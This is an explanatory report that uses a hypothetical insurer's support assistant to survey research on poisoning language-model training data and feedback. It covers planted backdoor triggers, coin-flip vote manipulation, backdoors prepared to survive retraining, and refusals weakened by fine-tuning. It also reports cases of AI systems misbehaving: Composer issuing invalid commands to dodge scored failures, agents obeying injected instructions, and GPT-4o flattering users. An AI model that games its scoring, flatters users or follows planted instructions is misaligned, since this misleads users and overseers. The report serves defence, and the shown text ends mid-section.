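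The insurer's tickets all have much the same form, so the honest ones could provide this kind of contrast. The effect may be uncommon in practice, since the experiments used models of at most 8 billion parameters and other poison works well by itself. Still, it makes testing suspicious tickets separately less reliable. The insurer might train a test model only on those tickets and see nothing wrong, but the same tickets might still plant a backdoor in Saturday's run.

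### What this means for the insurer

If an attacker sent 250 tickets in one week, those tickets would make up 0.6% of that week's 40,000. The number 250 is only an example, taken from pretraining for one simple behaviour, and is not a threshold for fine-tuning. In the fine-tuning experiments above, the number needed ranged from about ten examples to about 3,000.

An alarm based on the percentage of tickets that share an unusual phrase would become less sensitive as the insurer's history grew. If it went off above 0.5% of the training tickets, it would catch 250 such tickets in a single week's data. It would miss the same 250 in a year's history of about two million tickets, where they would make up only 0.012%. An attacker who sent five a week for 50 weeks would keep the percentage about that low in every weekly batch too.

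It would be better for a program to search the whole training store for rare phrases that appear in, say, 20 or more tickets and usually get the same kind of reply. The search would also pick up email signatures, template sentences and mentions of the Moorfield boiler recall, so somebody would have to look through the results.

In all of these experiments, the researchers poisoned their own models. The results are good evidence of how much poisoned data it takes to compromise a model, but much weaker evidence of how likely an outsider is to get that data into the training set. Souly and colleagues say that the practicality of attacking fine-tuning data is less well studied than that of attacking the public web.

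### Filtering the tickets

Filters work well against crude backdoors. Draganov and colleagues tested two on a standard dataset whose trigger was the made-up word "BadMagick". One flagged words that were unusually common compared with normal text, and the other used GPT-5.1-mini to find suspicious themes and remove matching records. Both caught every poisoned record. The word filter flagged no clean records, while the AI filter flagged 6% of them. At the insurer, that 6% would be about 2,400 clean tickets a week. Checking those and the 250 poisoned ones at a minute each would take one person about 44 hours, far less time than reading all 40,000.

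The same filters caught less than 6% of the records in the *Phantom Transfer* attack, even when the team told GPT-5.1-mini exactly how the attack worked and which subject it promoted. After that filtering, GPT-4.1 still named Catholicism as its favourite in 66% of answers. Having another model reword every record reduced this only to 44%. The filters had little to detect because no single record looked wrong. The insurer's customers are unlikely to mount this attack, but a customer could choose an ordinary phrase as a trigger instead of a strange word, which a word filter would have much more trouble catching.

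Filters that look at how quickly a model learns each record can mistake clean records for poison. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) found that image classifiers learned the poisoned examples of nine attacks much faster than clean ones, so a low loss early in training is a warning sign. But many clean examples are also easy to learn, and at the insurer these would include every reply that staff copied from a template. *TraceGuard* (2026), which filters datasets of images and text, found all the poison in one test where it made up a quarter of the data, but threw out a third of the clean examples. Its rules can also miss small amounts of poison, which is what the insurer should worry about most.

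### Limiting each contributor and tracing the damage

The insurer could also cap how many tickets from one person enter the training data. With a limit of five per person per year, an attacker would need 50 people to contribute 250 tickets in a year. The limit should apply to policy numbers rather than email addresses, because email addresses are free to create, while insurance policies cost money and leave records. Most honest customers write fewer than five tickets a year, so the cap would hardly affect them. It wouldn't stop a contractor who labels thousands of tickets or an employee who writes thousands of replies, so the insurer would need to check samples of their work.

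If staff notice that the model approves claims containing a certain phrase, they can search the training store for that phrase. This only works if the store records who sent each ticket, who replied and which training runs used it. Without a known phrase, tracing is much harder. Removing one record at a time and retraining would reveal nothing, because the remaining records would keep the backdoor working. Under the formula for Llama, removing one of 100 poisoned examples leaves the success rate at 86%.

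The insurer would have to remove a whole suspected group, such as all the tickets from one sender, and compare models trained with and without it. Both versions have to keep the rest of the data, given what Clarke and colleagues found. Each version also needs several runs, because the success rate in the *SilentCall* experiments varied from 23% to 99.7% by chance alone. With a large model, this could easily take longer than the week between releases, so the insurer should return to an earlier snapshot while it investigates.

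If a model can take actions, the insurer can check those too. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that examines each command before it runs, first with a small classifier and then, for the riskiest commands, with a language model that reads the conversation. It caught every malicious command and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones. All the malicious commands were the same upload in different conversations, so the perfect score is little evidence of how the monitor would handle other attacks. The monitor has an important advantage over a data filter because it doesn't need to know the trigger or find the poisoned tickets.

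## How user ratings can change what a model says

Each thumbs-up from a customer affects which answers the model will give in future. The customer only judges answers that the model wrote, whereas in most poisoning experiments so far, the attacker wrote the answers that the model trained on. Ratings from strangers can still be a risk, because customers have more control than it appears over which answers come up for rating.

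### From a thumbs-up to a change in the weights

Suppose the insurer starts using its customers' upvotes and downvotes for preference tuning. One method that can learn from single votes is Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, used for most of their experiments at MIT. For each rated answer, the training program computes a loss and adjusts the weights to lower it:

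loss = 1 − σ(f × β × [r(x, y) − z₀(x)])

r(x, y) = log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

- x is the user's question, and y is the model's answer.
- f is 1 for an upvote and −1 for a downvote.
- π(y | x) is the probability of the answer under the model in training, and π_ref(y | x) is its probability under a fixed copy from before training. So r measures how much more likely the answer has become.
- z₀(x) is the average of r over the model's own answers to the question, which measures how far the model has moved overall.
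- β sets how strongly the loss responds to these changes. The MIT team used 0.1.
- σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

Before training, the two models are identical, so r and z₀ are 0 and the loss is 0.5. If training doubles the probability of an upvoted answer and z₀ stays at 0, r rises to 0.69 and the loss falls to about 0.483. For a downvoted answer, the same doubling would raise the loss to 0.517, so the program makes that answer less likely.

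Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) needs two answers to the same question, one preferred to the other. It trains the language model to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. An older method first trains a separate reward model to predict people's ratings, then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

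### Making the model offer a false answer

Suppose the insurer's policies exclude slow leaks, and an attacker wants the assistant to tell customers that they are covered. Waiting for the assistant to make that mistake so he can upvote it might take a long time, so the MIT team's attacker asks the model to flip a coin and give the true answer on heads and the false one on tails. He upvotes the false answer when it appears and can downvote the true one. He never touches the training data directly, and any ordinary user could cast the same votes.

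The coin flip matters because votes have the most effect on answers the model gives about half the time. If the model gives the false answer with probability p, the attacker can upvote it in a fraction p of attempts. As in ordinary fine-tuning, each upvote raises the answer's score roughly in proportion to 1 − p, so the average increase per attempt is roughly proportional to p(1 − p). This product is 0.25 when p is 50%, but only about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%.

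*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the same factor for reinforcement learning on a reward model. If training doubles the odds of an answer, one the model gave 50% of the time rises to 67%, while one it gave 1% of the time rises only to 2%.

The attacker still needs the false answer to appear when nobody mentions a coin. In the stronger version of the attack, he ends his request with the real question, such as "Does my policy cover a slow leak?" Training may then connect the false answer with the question as well as with the coin flip.

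### What 200 false votes did

Hillel and colleagues tested this on Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They trained an adapter on 2,000 rated examples, 200 of them poisoned and the rest from a public set of ordinary feedback. In one test, they tried to make the model favor the false claim that an invented animal called a wag lives in the African jungle. Before the attack, the model chose that claim over the correct answer in 5% of two-option questions. They also tried false financial headlines, which the model chose 34% of the time before the attack, and Python code that disables the check on a website's security certificate.

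| What the attacker promoted | False or insecure option chosen | Effect on open answers |
|---|---|---|
| Invented animal, coin flip only | 51% | Little or none |
| Invented animal, coin flip and question | 65% | Little or none |
| False financial news | 81% | Little or none |
| Insecure code | 53% | In 60% of answers |

General test scores barely moved, so a routine check of the model's abilities would not have revealed the attack. Adding honest feedback didn't cancel the attack. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time, up from 34% before the attack. This fits the earlier finding that the number of poisoned records often matters more than their share.

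The insecure code is the most worrying result because it appeared in open-ended answers, which is how people normally use a coding model. The model could already write insecure code, so the votes only had to make it do so more often. For the invented animal, the votes had to make the model contradict what it would otherwise have said.

### Where the attack fell short

False facts rarely appeared in the model's answers to open questions. After training on datasets of up to 5,000 examples, with as many as 40% of them poisoned, the model still answered open questions about wags and financial news much as it had before. False content appeared only when 5,000 of 10,000 examples were poisoned, and then in 16% of answers. No single customer could supply half of the insurer's ratings. The open-answer tests also used a lower learning rate and three training passes instead of one, which makes them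 hard to compare exactly with the two-option tests.

False facts can still appear in open answers after preference tuning. When the team put upvoted false answers to plain questions directly into the training data, 93% of open answers repeated the false claims. The coin-flip attacker can't insert such answers directly, and what the model learns from his requests seems to stay tied to those requests.

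Under DPO, the effects were much smaller. Hillel and colleagues report 11% for two-option questions and 5% for open answers, but do not make clear whether the 11% is the rate after the attack or the increase. They call these results comparable to those under KTO, but they are far below KTO's 51% and 65%. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) offers a possible reason for weak results under DPO. When 10% of the training pairs were poisoned, two models learned to prefer the attacker's answer on nearly all of the poisoned pairs, but they wrote such answers to only 30% and 7% of new questions. DPO trains a model to widen the gap in likelihood between two answers, and the gap can widen without the preferred answer becoming likely.

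DPO is still not a defence against poisoning. In *DPOison-VL* (2026), an attack on a model that answers questions about images remained effective through five passes of DPO with 8% of the data poisoned.

Using a separate reward model can make it harder for a rater to manipulate the language model. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated a dishonest paid rater who added the word "SUDO" to harmful requests and preferred the more harmful answer. Poisoning 0.5% of the ratings (212) cut the reward model's accuracy at picking out the safer answer from 75% to 44% when the word was present. The rater had to poison about 5% to make the final language model give harmful answers to requests containing the word. During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores new answers that the rater never sees, so the rater has less influence.

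The MIT experiments have two other limits. The team generated the poisoned examples with a program instead of collecting real clicks, though it separately confirmed that models comply with the coin-flip request. GPT-5, for example, gave the attacker's answer 43% of the time. The team also trained only open models, so it didn't test whether a commercial provider's filters would have caught the votes.

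### When users can correct the answer

Code assistants often collect users' edits as well as their votes. If a programmer accepts a suggestion and then edits it, the edited version can become training data. An attacker can therefore write the answer the model trains on, instead of only rating answers the model produced.

In *FDI*, Sun, Du and colleagues (2024) attacked a local code assistant that trained on its users' corrections in five rounds. In the last round, they poisoned 9 of the 85,082 corrected suggestions. Each poisoned sample paired a common piece of code, the trigger, with a malicious completion. They tested three such backdoors separately. After the trigger, the model suggested an outdated encryption protocol in 69% of attempts, an advertisement in 21%, and the installation of a library with a misspelled name in 29%. The model was tiny by current standards, with 350 million parameters,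 and the study used public code in place of real users' corrections.

The attacker could also find out which corrections the filter would accept. Sun and colleagues first submitted batches of harmless corrections, each built to test a different rule, and waited for the next version. Any batch that changed the model's output must have passed the filter. Because the insurer releases a new version every week, an attacker could run such a test 52 times a year.

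The insurer should therefore treat a box that invites customers to suggest a better answer as much riskier than a pair of voting buttons. Text from that box needs the same checks for poisoning as the emails.

### Flattery without an attacker

Honest ratings can also make a model worse. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April. The restoration took about a day.

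The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the new reward and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked good separately, but that together they may have caused the problem.

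Shapira and colleagues measured how often this kind of reward favours agreement. They took questions in which the user states a wrong belief, generated 64 answers that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public reward models. Agreement got the higher average score on 30% to 40% of the questions. When the team generated several answers and kept the one with the best score, the model agreed more often on those questions and less often on the rest. Ratings can therefore push a model towards flattery on a large minority of questions.

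They suspect that the bias is worst when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, because that person may share the mistake. Every customer who rates the insurer's assistant is in this position. A customer who wrongly believes that his policy covers slow leaks will probably rate "yes" higher than a correct explanation of why it doesn't.

OpenAI's tests missed the problem. The automated tests gave good results, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. A small group of users seemed to like the new model in a trial, but such trials count thumbs-up votes, among other things, and the model had been trained partly on those votes. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the numbers were good.

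OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and giving more weight to hands-on testing. It also committed to blocking a release over behaviour or personality problems even when the measured results look good. The insurer could take the simpler precaution of judging each update partly on a measure that customers' votes can't influence, such as whether its answers agree with the policy.

### Answers that return as training data

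The model's own answers also go back into training. OpenAI says it fine-tunes on ideal responses "written by humans or existing models". At the insurer, the Friday export copies the assistant's conversations. If staff start using the assistant to draft their emails, some "staff replies" will also be written by the model. A mistake made by one version of the model can then become a training example for the next.

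Small changes can add up quickly. Suppose the assistant wrongly agrees with a customer in 20% of doubtful cases, and each week's votes multiply the odds of agreement by 1.2. The rate is 23% after one update, 61% after ten and 91% after twenty. The rate never rises by more than five percentage points in a week, so a comparison with last week's snapshot might never raise an alarm. KTO's reference model doesn't stop the drift either if the insurer uses last week's snapshot for it. A comparison with a fixed version from several months earlier would show the change clearly.

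These numbers are invented, and real drift might slow down or reverse. But the example shows why the insurer should record whether a person or a model wrote each reply, and which version of the model. Without that record, the insurer can't remove a faulty version's answers from the training store. It also needs the record to remove private data. If the assistant repeats a customer's phone number in an answer, the number can return to training through the log even after she has had her own tickets deleted.

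Reading the answers may not be enough to find the faulty ones, as the *Phantom Transfer* attack showed.

### Reinforcement learning from live use

Cursor has taken this feedback loop furthest. By September 2025, its suggestion model, Tab, handled over 400 million requests a day. Jackson and colleagues at Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect users' reactions for the next training step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. In 2026, Cursor applied the same approach to Composer, which edits code and runs commands.

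Composer learned to exploit flaws in how it was scored. At first, the training program discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command to one of its tools. A failed task lowered the score but a discarded example did not, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. The team fixed this by counting those examples as failures. Jackson and colleagues argue that such flaws are more likely in live training but also easier to notice, because real users complain when their work doesn't get done.

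That argument is convincing for a broken command but weaker for faults that users like, such as flattery, or don't notice, such as a missing security check in working code.

*Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a fault of the second kind in experiments with OpenClaw, a personal agent that reads files and sends messages for its user. During training, a simulated user asked the agent to read something and complete the task described there, and thanked it for doing so. In the tests, the user asked only for a summary or a report of the contents, but an outsider had added an instruction to the text. The table shows how often the agent carried out that instruction, averaged over five tasks.

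| Model | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.2% | 18.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 7.2% | 46.5% |
| Inkling-Small | 3.0% | 6.0% |

No attacker took part in the training. The user's thanks rewarded the action but did not indicate that it was acceptable only because the user had asked for it. However, the rate rose in only 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task.

To find the cause, the team used a version of the agent that learns by writing notes for itself instead of changing its weights. Training on users' thanks raised the success rate of the outsider's instructions from 0% to 35.8%. Adding ordinary conversations about files that contained no task left the rate at 35.0%. It fell to 5.8% only when the added files did contain a task and the user praised the agent for leaving it alone.

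On one task, an agent that learned from notes delivered the requested summary 97.5% of the time, up from 44.2%, but also added somebody to a chat channel without permission in 62.5% of conversations. Tests that look only at the user's task could easily miss the unauthorized additions. Wang and colleagues studied short training periods with scripted feedback, so the size of the effect after months of real use is unknown.

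### Caps, identity checks and delay

The insurer could easily filter out the crudest coin-flip requests by ignoring votes on any answer whose text already appears in the customer's question. This would catch the invented animal and the false news. It would work less well against the insecure code, because that request only named a setting and left the model to write the rest.

The insurer could also cap votes per policy, as it could cap tickets. A limit of five a year would make an attack harder but wouldn't stop it. Sun and colleagues estimate that about ten accounts would be enough to attack a code assistant with 100,000 users who share their data. They assume that each false account gives no more feedback than an honest one, so a cap at the normal level would not increase the number of accounts an attacker needs.

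Identity checks make those accounts harder to get, but a company that runs them only after an attack may have little honest feedback left to use. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined a public system in which accounts rate AI agents. When the study removed ratings from accounts that appeared to share a source of funding, many agents had no valid ratings left. Those ratings were not being used to train a model, but training feedback could shrink in the same way.

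Neither measure helps much against flattery, because the votes that cause it come from thousands of real customers, each voting once.

Delaying the use of votes is more likely to work there. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the update, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. If the insurer waited two months before using a vote, it could check what had happened since. By then, a customer who upvoted "slow leaks are covered" might have had a claim refused, and the insurer could discard the vote. An attacker who never makes a claim leaves no such evidence, so delay alone wouldn't remove his votes.

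The insurer loses little by waiting, because KTO can learn from stored votes. Cursor would lose much more, because its method works best on reactions to the current version of its model.

### Comparison with trusted raters

Sun and colleagues tried three existing detectors on poisoned feedback, and none worked. In one test, the best detector caught 52% of the malicious content but also flagged 46% of the clean content, which is barely better than chance. The researchers suggest collecting feedback from verified users and training a model to find other feedback that differs from it, but they didn't test this.

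*Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect some benefit from checking raters against a trusted estimate of an answer's quality. Suppose the estimate is wrong by s on average, and the training program gives less weight to raters who differ from it by more than s. A dishonest rater whose ratings are wrong by b on average will differ from the estimate by at least b − s. To avoid losing influence, he needs b − s ≤ s, so b can be at most 2s.

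This limits the average error, but a rater can still tell a few large lies. If s is half a star, a rater who is honest 49 times and wrong by four stars once will differ from the estimate by about 0.57 stars on average, and would be hard to distinguish from a careless customer. But at that rate he would need 5,000 ratings to plant 100 false ones. A strict cap weakens this defence, because five votes are too few to judge anybody by.

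Trusted raters can also have their own interests. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that raters may misreport their preferences to bring a model closer to their own goals. The insurer's support staff, for example, might prefer an assistant that sends them fewer difficult cases.

A more direct method is to have someone other than the person who asked rate the answer. Rando and Tramèr suggest this as a protection against dishonest raters, and Shapira and colleagues expect it to reduce flattery. The insurer can't hire someone to rate every conversation, but each week staff could rate 400 upvoted answers for accuracy without seeing who had voted. At a minute per answer, this would take less than seven hours. If 1% of the upvotes were part of an attack, the sample would contain about four of them. Four upvotes for the same false statement about slow leaks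 should be enough to make someone look for the rest.

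## What later retraining removes and what it leaves

Suppose a few dozen poisoned tickets got past the insurer's filters in March and planted a backdoor. The attacker then stopped, and by December the model had trained on well over a million clean tickets. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 offer some evidence that this clean training would have removed the backdoor, but backdoors often survived in part, and attackers can design them to last. Ordinary training can also weaken the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, which the insurer wants to keep.

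### Coding agents built on a backdoored model

*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examines the case where a firm unknowingly starts from a model somebody else has tampered with. Many firms build on other people's models. Cursor, for example, based Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5.

The team planted a backdoor in three Qwen coding models. An agent running one of these models sent a file of secret keys to the attacker when the comment "# |TEST MODE|" appeared in its task or in code it was reading. The team then trained each model as an unsuspecting developer would, with 3,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 successful bug fixes and 150 steps of reinforcement learning on other programming tasks. None of this training involved the trigger.

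Before the developer's training, the ordinary backdoor worked in all 100 tests on each model. The table shows how often it worked afterwards, and how often a backdoor worked when the attacker had prepared the model to resist further training.

| Model size | Ordinary, after fine-tuning | Ordinary, after reinforcement learning | Prepared, after fine-tuning | Prepared, after reinforcement learning |
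|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the ordinary backdoor, but an attacker could still use what remained. At a 7% success rate, someone who placed the comment in twenty files would have about a 77% chance of at least one success, if the attempts were independent.

Reinforcement learning changed very little. In a second test, with the trigger at the earliest possible point in the task, the ordinary backdoor's rate in the largest model rose from 6% to 12%, and the team can't explain why. However, the reinforcement learning used a hundredth of the fine-tuning's learning rate and a twentieth of its steps, so it probably changed the weights much less. More steps or a higher learning rate might remove more of the backdoor. Zhan and colleagues cite a similar result from *Malice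 in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025), in which reinforcement learning made web-browsing and tool-using agents better at their tasks but left the backdoor almost unchanged.

More fine-tuning helped mainly when the data was new. Another 3,100 steps on the same bug fixes lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's rate from 20% to 17%, and 3,100 steps on new records then lowered it to 2%. The new records were failed attempts at bug fixes, so novelty may not be the only reason for the larger drop. The result is still encouraging for the insurer, which gets new tickets every week.

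A careful buyer might have rejected the largest model before training it, because planting the backdoor cut the number of benchmark tasks it solved from 101 to 20 out of 300. The benchmark could not have shown a similar drop in the smaller models, which solved none of the tasks even before the backdoor was planted.

### Why some backdoors survive

Zhan and colleagues explain survival with a first-order expansion, which estimates the effect of one small training step from the slopes at the starting point:

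L_bd(θ′) ≈ L_bd(θ) − η × (G_bd · G_cl)

- L_bd is the backdoor loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the malicious command when the trigger is present. A strong backdoor has a low loss.
- θ stands for the weights before a step of ordinary training, and θ′ for the weights after it.
- η is the learning rate.
- G_bd and G_cl are the gradients of the backdoor loss and the ordinary loss. Here, each lists how fast that loss rises as each weight increases.
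- The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results.

If a model has two weights, a backdoor gradient of (3, 1) and an ordinary gradient of (1, −2), the dot product of the gradients is 3 − 2 = 1. One step of ordinary training at a learning rate of 0.01 then lowers the backdoor loss by about 0.01, which makes the backdoor slightly stronger. If the ordinary gradient were (−1, 2), the dot product would be −1 and the step would weaken the backdoor.

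Whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning therefore depends on its initial strength and on how well its gradient agrees with that of ordinary training. The team tested both factors by making many variants of one backdoored model. Among variants with gradient agreement close to zero, the weakest backdoors worked 23% of the time after fine-tuning and the strongest up to 95%. Among variants of similar strength, survival generally rose with agreement, though not smoothly.

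To prepare a model, the attacker trains an adapter that improves both factors and merges it into the weights before release. The attacker doesn't need the developer's data, because similar public tasks give a good enough estimate of the ordinary gradient. On the 7-billion-parameter model, preparation cut the backdoor loss about thirtyfold and raised the agreement from −0.079 to +0.016. The first steps of ordinary training should therefore have reinforced the backdoor. The expansion can't predict what happens over 3,000 steps, because the gradients change during training.

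Preparation also made this backdoor easier to detect. Before the developer's training, the prepared model sent the secret keys in 5% of tests without the trigger, so a buyer who ran it on a hundred ordinary tasks and checked every command would probably have noticed.

### Several rounds of retraining

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared in December 2025, is closer to the insurer's repeated updates. The researchers used models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters that judged whether a text was positive or negative, but wrote "sorry, I cannot answer that" when the trigger was present. They fine-tuned the models on clean examples of the same task, and then on maths and programming problems.

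On a Llama model, a backdoor with an ordinary trigger made of rare words worked 87% of the time before retraining, 4% after the first round of retraining and 2% after the second. The team then searched for trigger wording whose gradient pointed in nearly the same direction as the ordinary task's gradient. Backdoors with those triggers still worked 99% to 100% of the time after both rounds on all three models.

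Gradient agreement mattered in both studies, but a well-chosen trigger improved survival less in the larger coding agents. In an earlier version of Zhan and colleagues' experiment, where the attacker's and developer's data partly overlapped, such a trigger raised survival from 40% to 52%. Preparing the weights alone raised it to 80%, and doing both raised it to 100%.

Firms that frequently retrain a model may mix in old examples so that it doesn't forget earlier skills. This can also preserve a backdoor. When Cui and colleagues trained their largest model on maths and programming without old examples, the backdoor's success rate fell to 67% and the model's accuracy on the original task fell to 81%. When they mixed in clean examples of that task, accuracy was 88% and the backdoor worked every time.

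Backdoors from earlier stages of training can also survive. Hu and colleagues planted one in a 4-billion-parameter agent during pretraining. With 32 attempts at each prompt, it worked on 92.0% of prompts after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference tuning, and, as reported earlier, 92.7% after reinforcement learning. That last result came from poisoned documents that stated the malicious rule as a fact, while example conversations that demonstrated the rule gave only 3.2%. The backdoor survived more often in larger models, with a rate of 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters, whereas Zhan and colleagues' ordinary backdoors showed no such trend.

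A backdoor that rarely triggers after one update may return after another. *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes attempts to repeat Anthropic's 2024 *Sleeper Agents* experiments, in which backdoors survived safety training. In some Llama models with 70 billion parameters, training on examples of helpful and harmless behaviour did not remove the backdoor, but training the model to talk like a pirate seemed to. When further training stopped the pirate talk, the backdoor came back.

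### Poison in the firm's own data

The insurer could get a backdoor from the base model it downloaded or from its own tickets. The 74% result applies only to the base model, because a customer who sends emails can't prepare the model's weights. The customer could write a carefully chosen trigger into his emails, but the attackers in Cui and colleagues' study also controlled the training that planted the backdoor. Their result of 99% to 100% is therefore weak evidence of what a customer could achieve.

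The fading of ordinary backdoors is more likely to carry over. When Souly and colleagues put all their poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning, training on clean data cut the attack success rate to nearly zero within 100,000 examples, however many poisoned ones the model had seen. The insurer collects that many tickets in two and a half weeks, though its model and training settings may differ. However, *Thought-Transfer* (2026) reports that an attack on the reasoning of a 14-billion-parameter model still worked after three further passes over clean data.

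Clean training can't do much to remove a backdoor if the model keeps training on the poisoned data. This happens if the insurer retrains on its full history every Saturday, because that history includes the poisoned tickets from March. If it trains only on new tickets, the backdoor can start to fade once the attacker stops submitting poisoned ones.

If a firm trains adapters on a base model that contains a backdoor, the backdoor remains because the original weights stay fixed. A clean adapter can only counteract it, and each new adapter trained from the base has to do this from the beginning. Separate weekly adapters would make deletion requests easier, as described earlier, but each would be trained on only one week of clean tickets.

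A firm can correct a backdoored model much faster when it knows what the backdoor does. Souly and colleagues trained their German-answering GPT-3.5-turbo on German questions with English answers, without using the trigger, and 100 examples cut the attack success rate to below 30%. If the insurer learned that some hidden phrase made its assistant approve claims for slow leaks, it could train the assistant on many correct refusals of such claims. That would probably weaken the backdoor even if no one found the phrase.

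### How ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reported that fine-tuning on harmless data could make a model more likely to answer harmful requests. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on eight newer chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Of the 138 fine-tuned versions, 84 each answered at least 10 percentage points more of the harmful requests than the model it was tuned from.

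The effect depended heavily on the type of data. Llama-3.1-8B gave a plan for a bank robbery after training an adapter on 1,600 examples of general instructions and answers, but still refused after the same training on maths problems. Two sets of general instructions raised the share of harmful requests answered by a median of 22 percentage points, and programming instructions raised it by 15. Maths and medical exam questions mostly made little difference, though maths raised the share by 23 to 35 points on one model. The insurer's tickets are varied requests with helpful replies, so they probably resemble the general instructions more than the exam questions.

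*RefusalGuard* (2026), however, reports a substantial loss of safety in Llama-3.1-8B after adapter training on the same maths dataset. Cao and colleagues saw almost no change, possibly because they trained for only 200 steps and adapted only the attention matrices.

The weakened models' hidden states still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. Cao and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to each original model's hidden states at the end of a request. Without refitting, each classifier was at least 97.7% accurate on every fine-tuned version of its model, including one that answered 92% of harmful requests. The hidden states changed more just before the answer began, where those for harmful requests became more like those for harmless ones. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) similarly argues that fine-tuning disrupts the step between recognizing a harmful request and refusing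 it, and that this is why refusals are easy both to lose and to recover. The insurer might therefore use a classifier fitted to the original model to block harmful requests, though the classifiers in Cao and colleagues' study were less reliable on requests from unfamiliar sources.

Training on some helpful replies may weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests more than training on others. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) finds that training a model to answer harmless requests it wrongly refuses can also make it answer harmful ones. For example, a customer of the insurer might ask how to get into his own locked car. If the original model would refuse and a staff member explains what to do, training on that ticket could make the model refuse less in general.

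Developers can prevent some of the loss. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) removed the training examples with the largest gradients and cut the success rate of harmful requests on Llama-3.1-8B to less than a fifth of the rate after ordinary training. This filtering might also remove the unusual tickets that the insurer most wants the model to learn from. *RefusalGuard* protects the internal patterns that produce refusals, and it kept much more of the model's safety while maths scores stayed competitive. The order of training also matters. In an experiment cited in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026), safety suffered more when task training came after safety training than when it came before.

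### Do backdoors outlast safety training?

Backdoors may last longer than refusals because training on clean tickets barely counteracts a backdoor, as explained earlier, while training on each helpful reply may make the model slightly less likely to refuse.

The measurements don't show a general difference of this kind. Ordinary backdoors in the coding agents lost 80 to 93 percentage points, far more than refusals typically lost in Cao and colleagues' experiments. But the coding agents were trained for 3,000 steps and the chat models for only 200, on different data. Neither study measured both kinds of loss.

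Refusals outlasted the backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiment with Llama, which comes closer to a direct comparison. After further training on 100,000 harmless examples, the model almost never complied with a harmful request, even with the trigger. However, the team had trained the refusals along with the backdoor, and its data may have encouraged refusing. A version fine-tuned without poison refused 29% of harmless questions that sounded dangerous, up from 6% before fine-tuning.

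The evidence supports only the narrower claim that an attacker who prepares a backdoor can make it last, and that a developer who takes no precautions can quickly lose a model's refusals. A fair test would put prepared backdoors and protected refusals through the same training. Even if both faded at the same speed, backdoors would be the harder problem for the insurer, because it can measure refusals without knowing a secret phrase.

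### Testing when nobody knows the trigger

The insurer could send every new version the same 300 harmful requests. If the share answered rose from 1% to 11%, harmful answers would increase from 3 to 33, which is hard to miss. It should test every update because Cao and colleagues found differences of up to 26 points between runs that used the same model and data but different random seeds.

The same approach works badly for backdoors. Suppose one request in 10,000 contains the trigger, and the backdoor works 20% of the time. A test with 1,000 ordinary questions has about a 2% chance of activating the backdoor. If the trigger is a string of random characters, the chance is practically zero. Testers also can't list every possible trigger, because triggers don't have to be words. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) used the user's city, a range of network addresses, the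 language of the request and a formal tone as triggers.

Good scores on normal tasks do not show that a model is free of poisoning. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general tests after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. The *MetaBackdoor* attack still worked about 40% of the time after fine-tuning on an unrelated task, and the model's accuracy on that task was within 0.2 points of a clean model's.

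Clean training can make a backdoor harder to find. One of Souly and colleagues' poisoned models at first also reacted to phrases that resembled the trigger, so a tester could have found the backdoor without knowing the exact trigger. Further clean training quickly stopped those reactions. The trigger itself kept working, though its success rate slowly fell.

Tests that look inside the model can find some unknown triggers:

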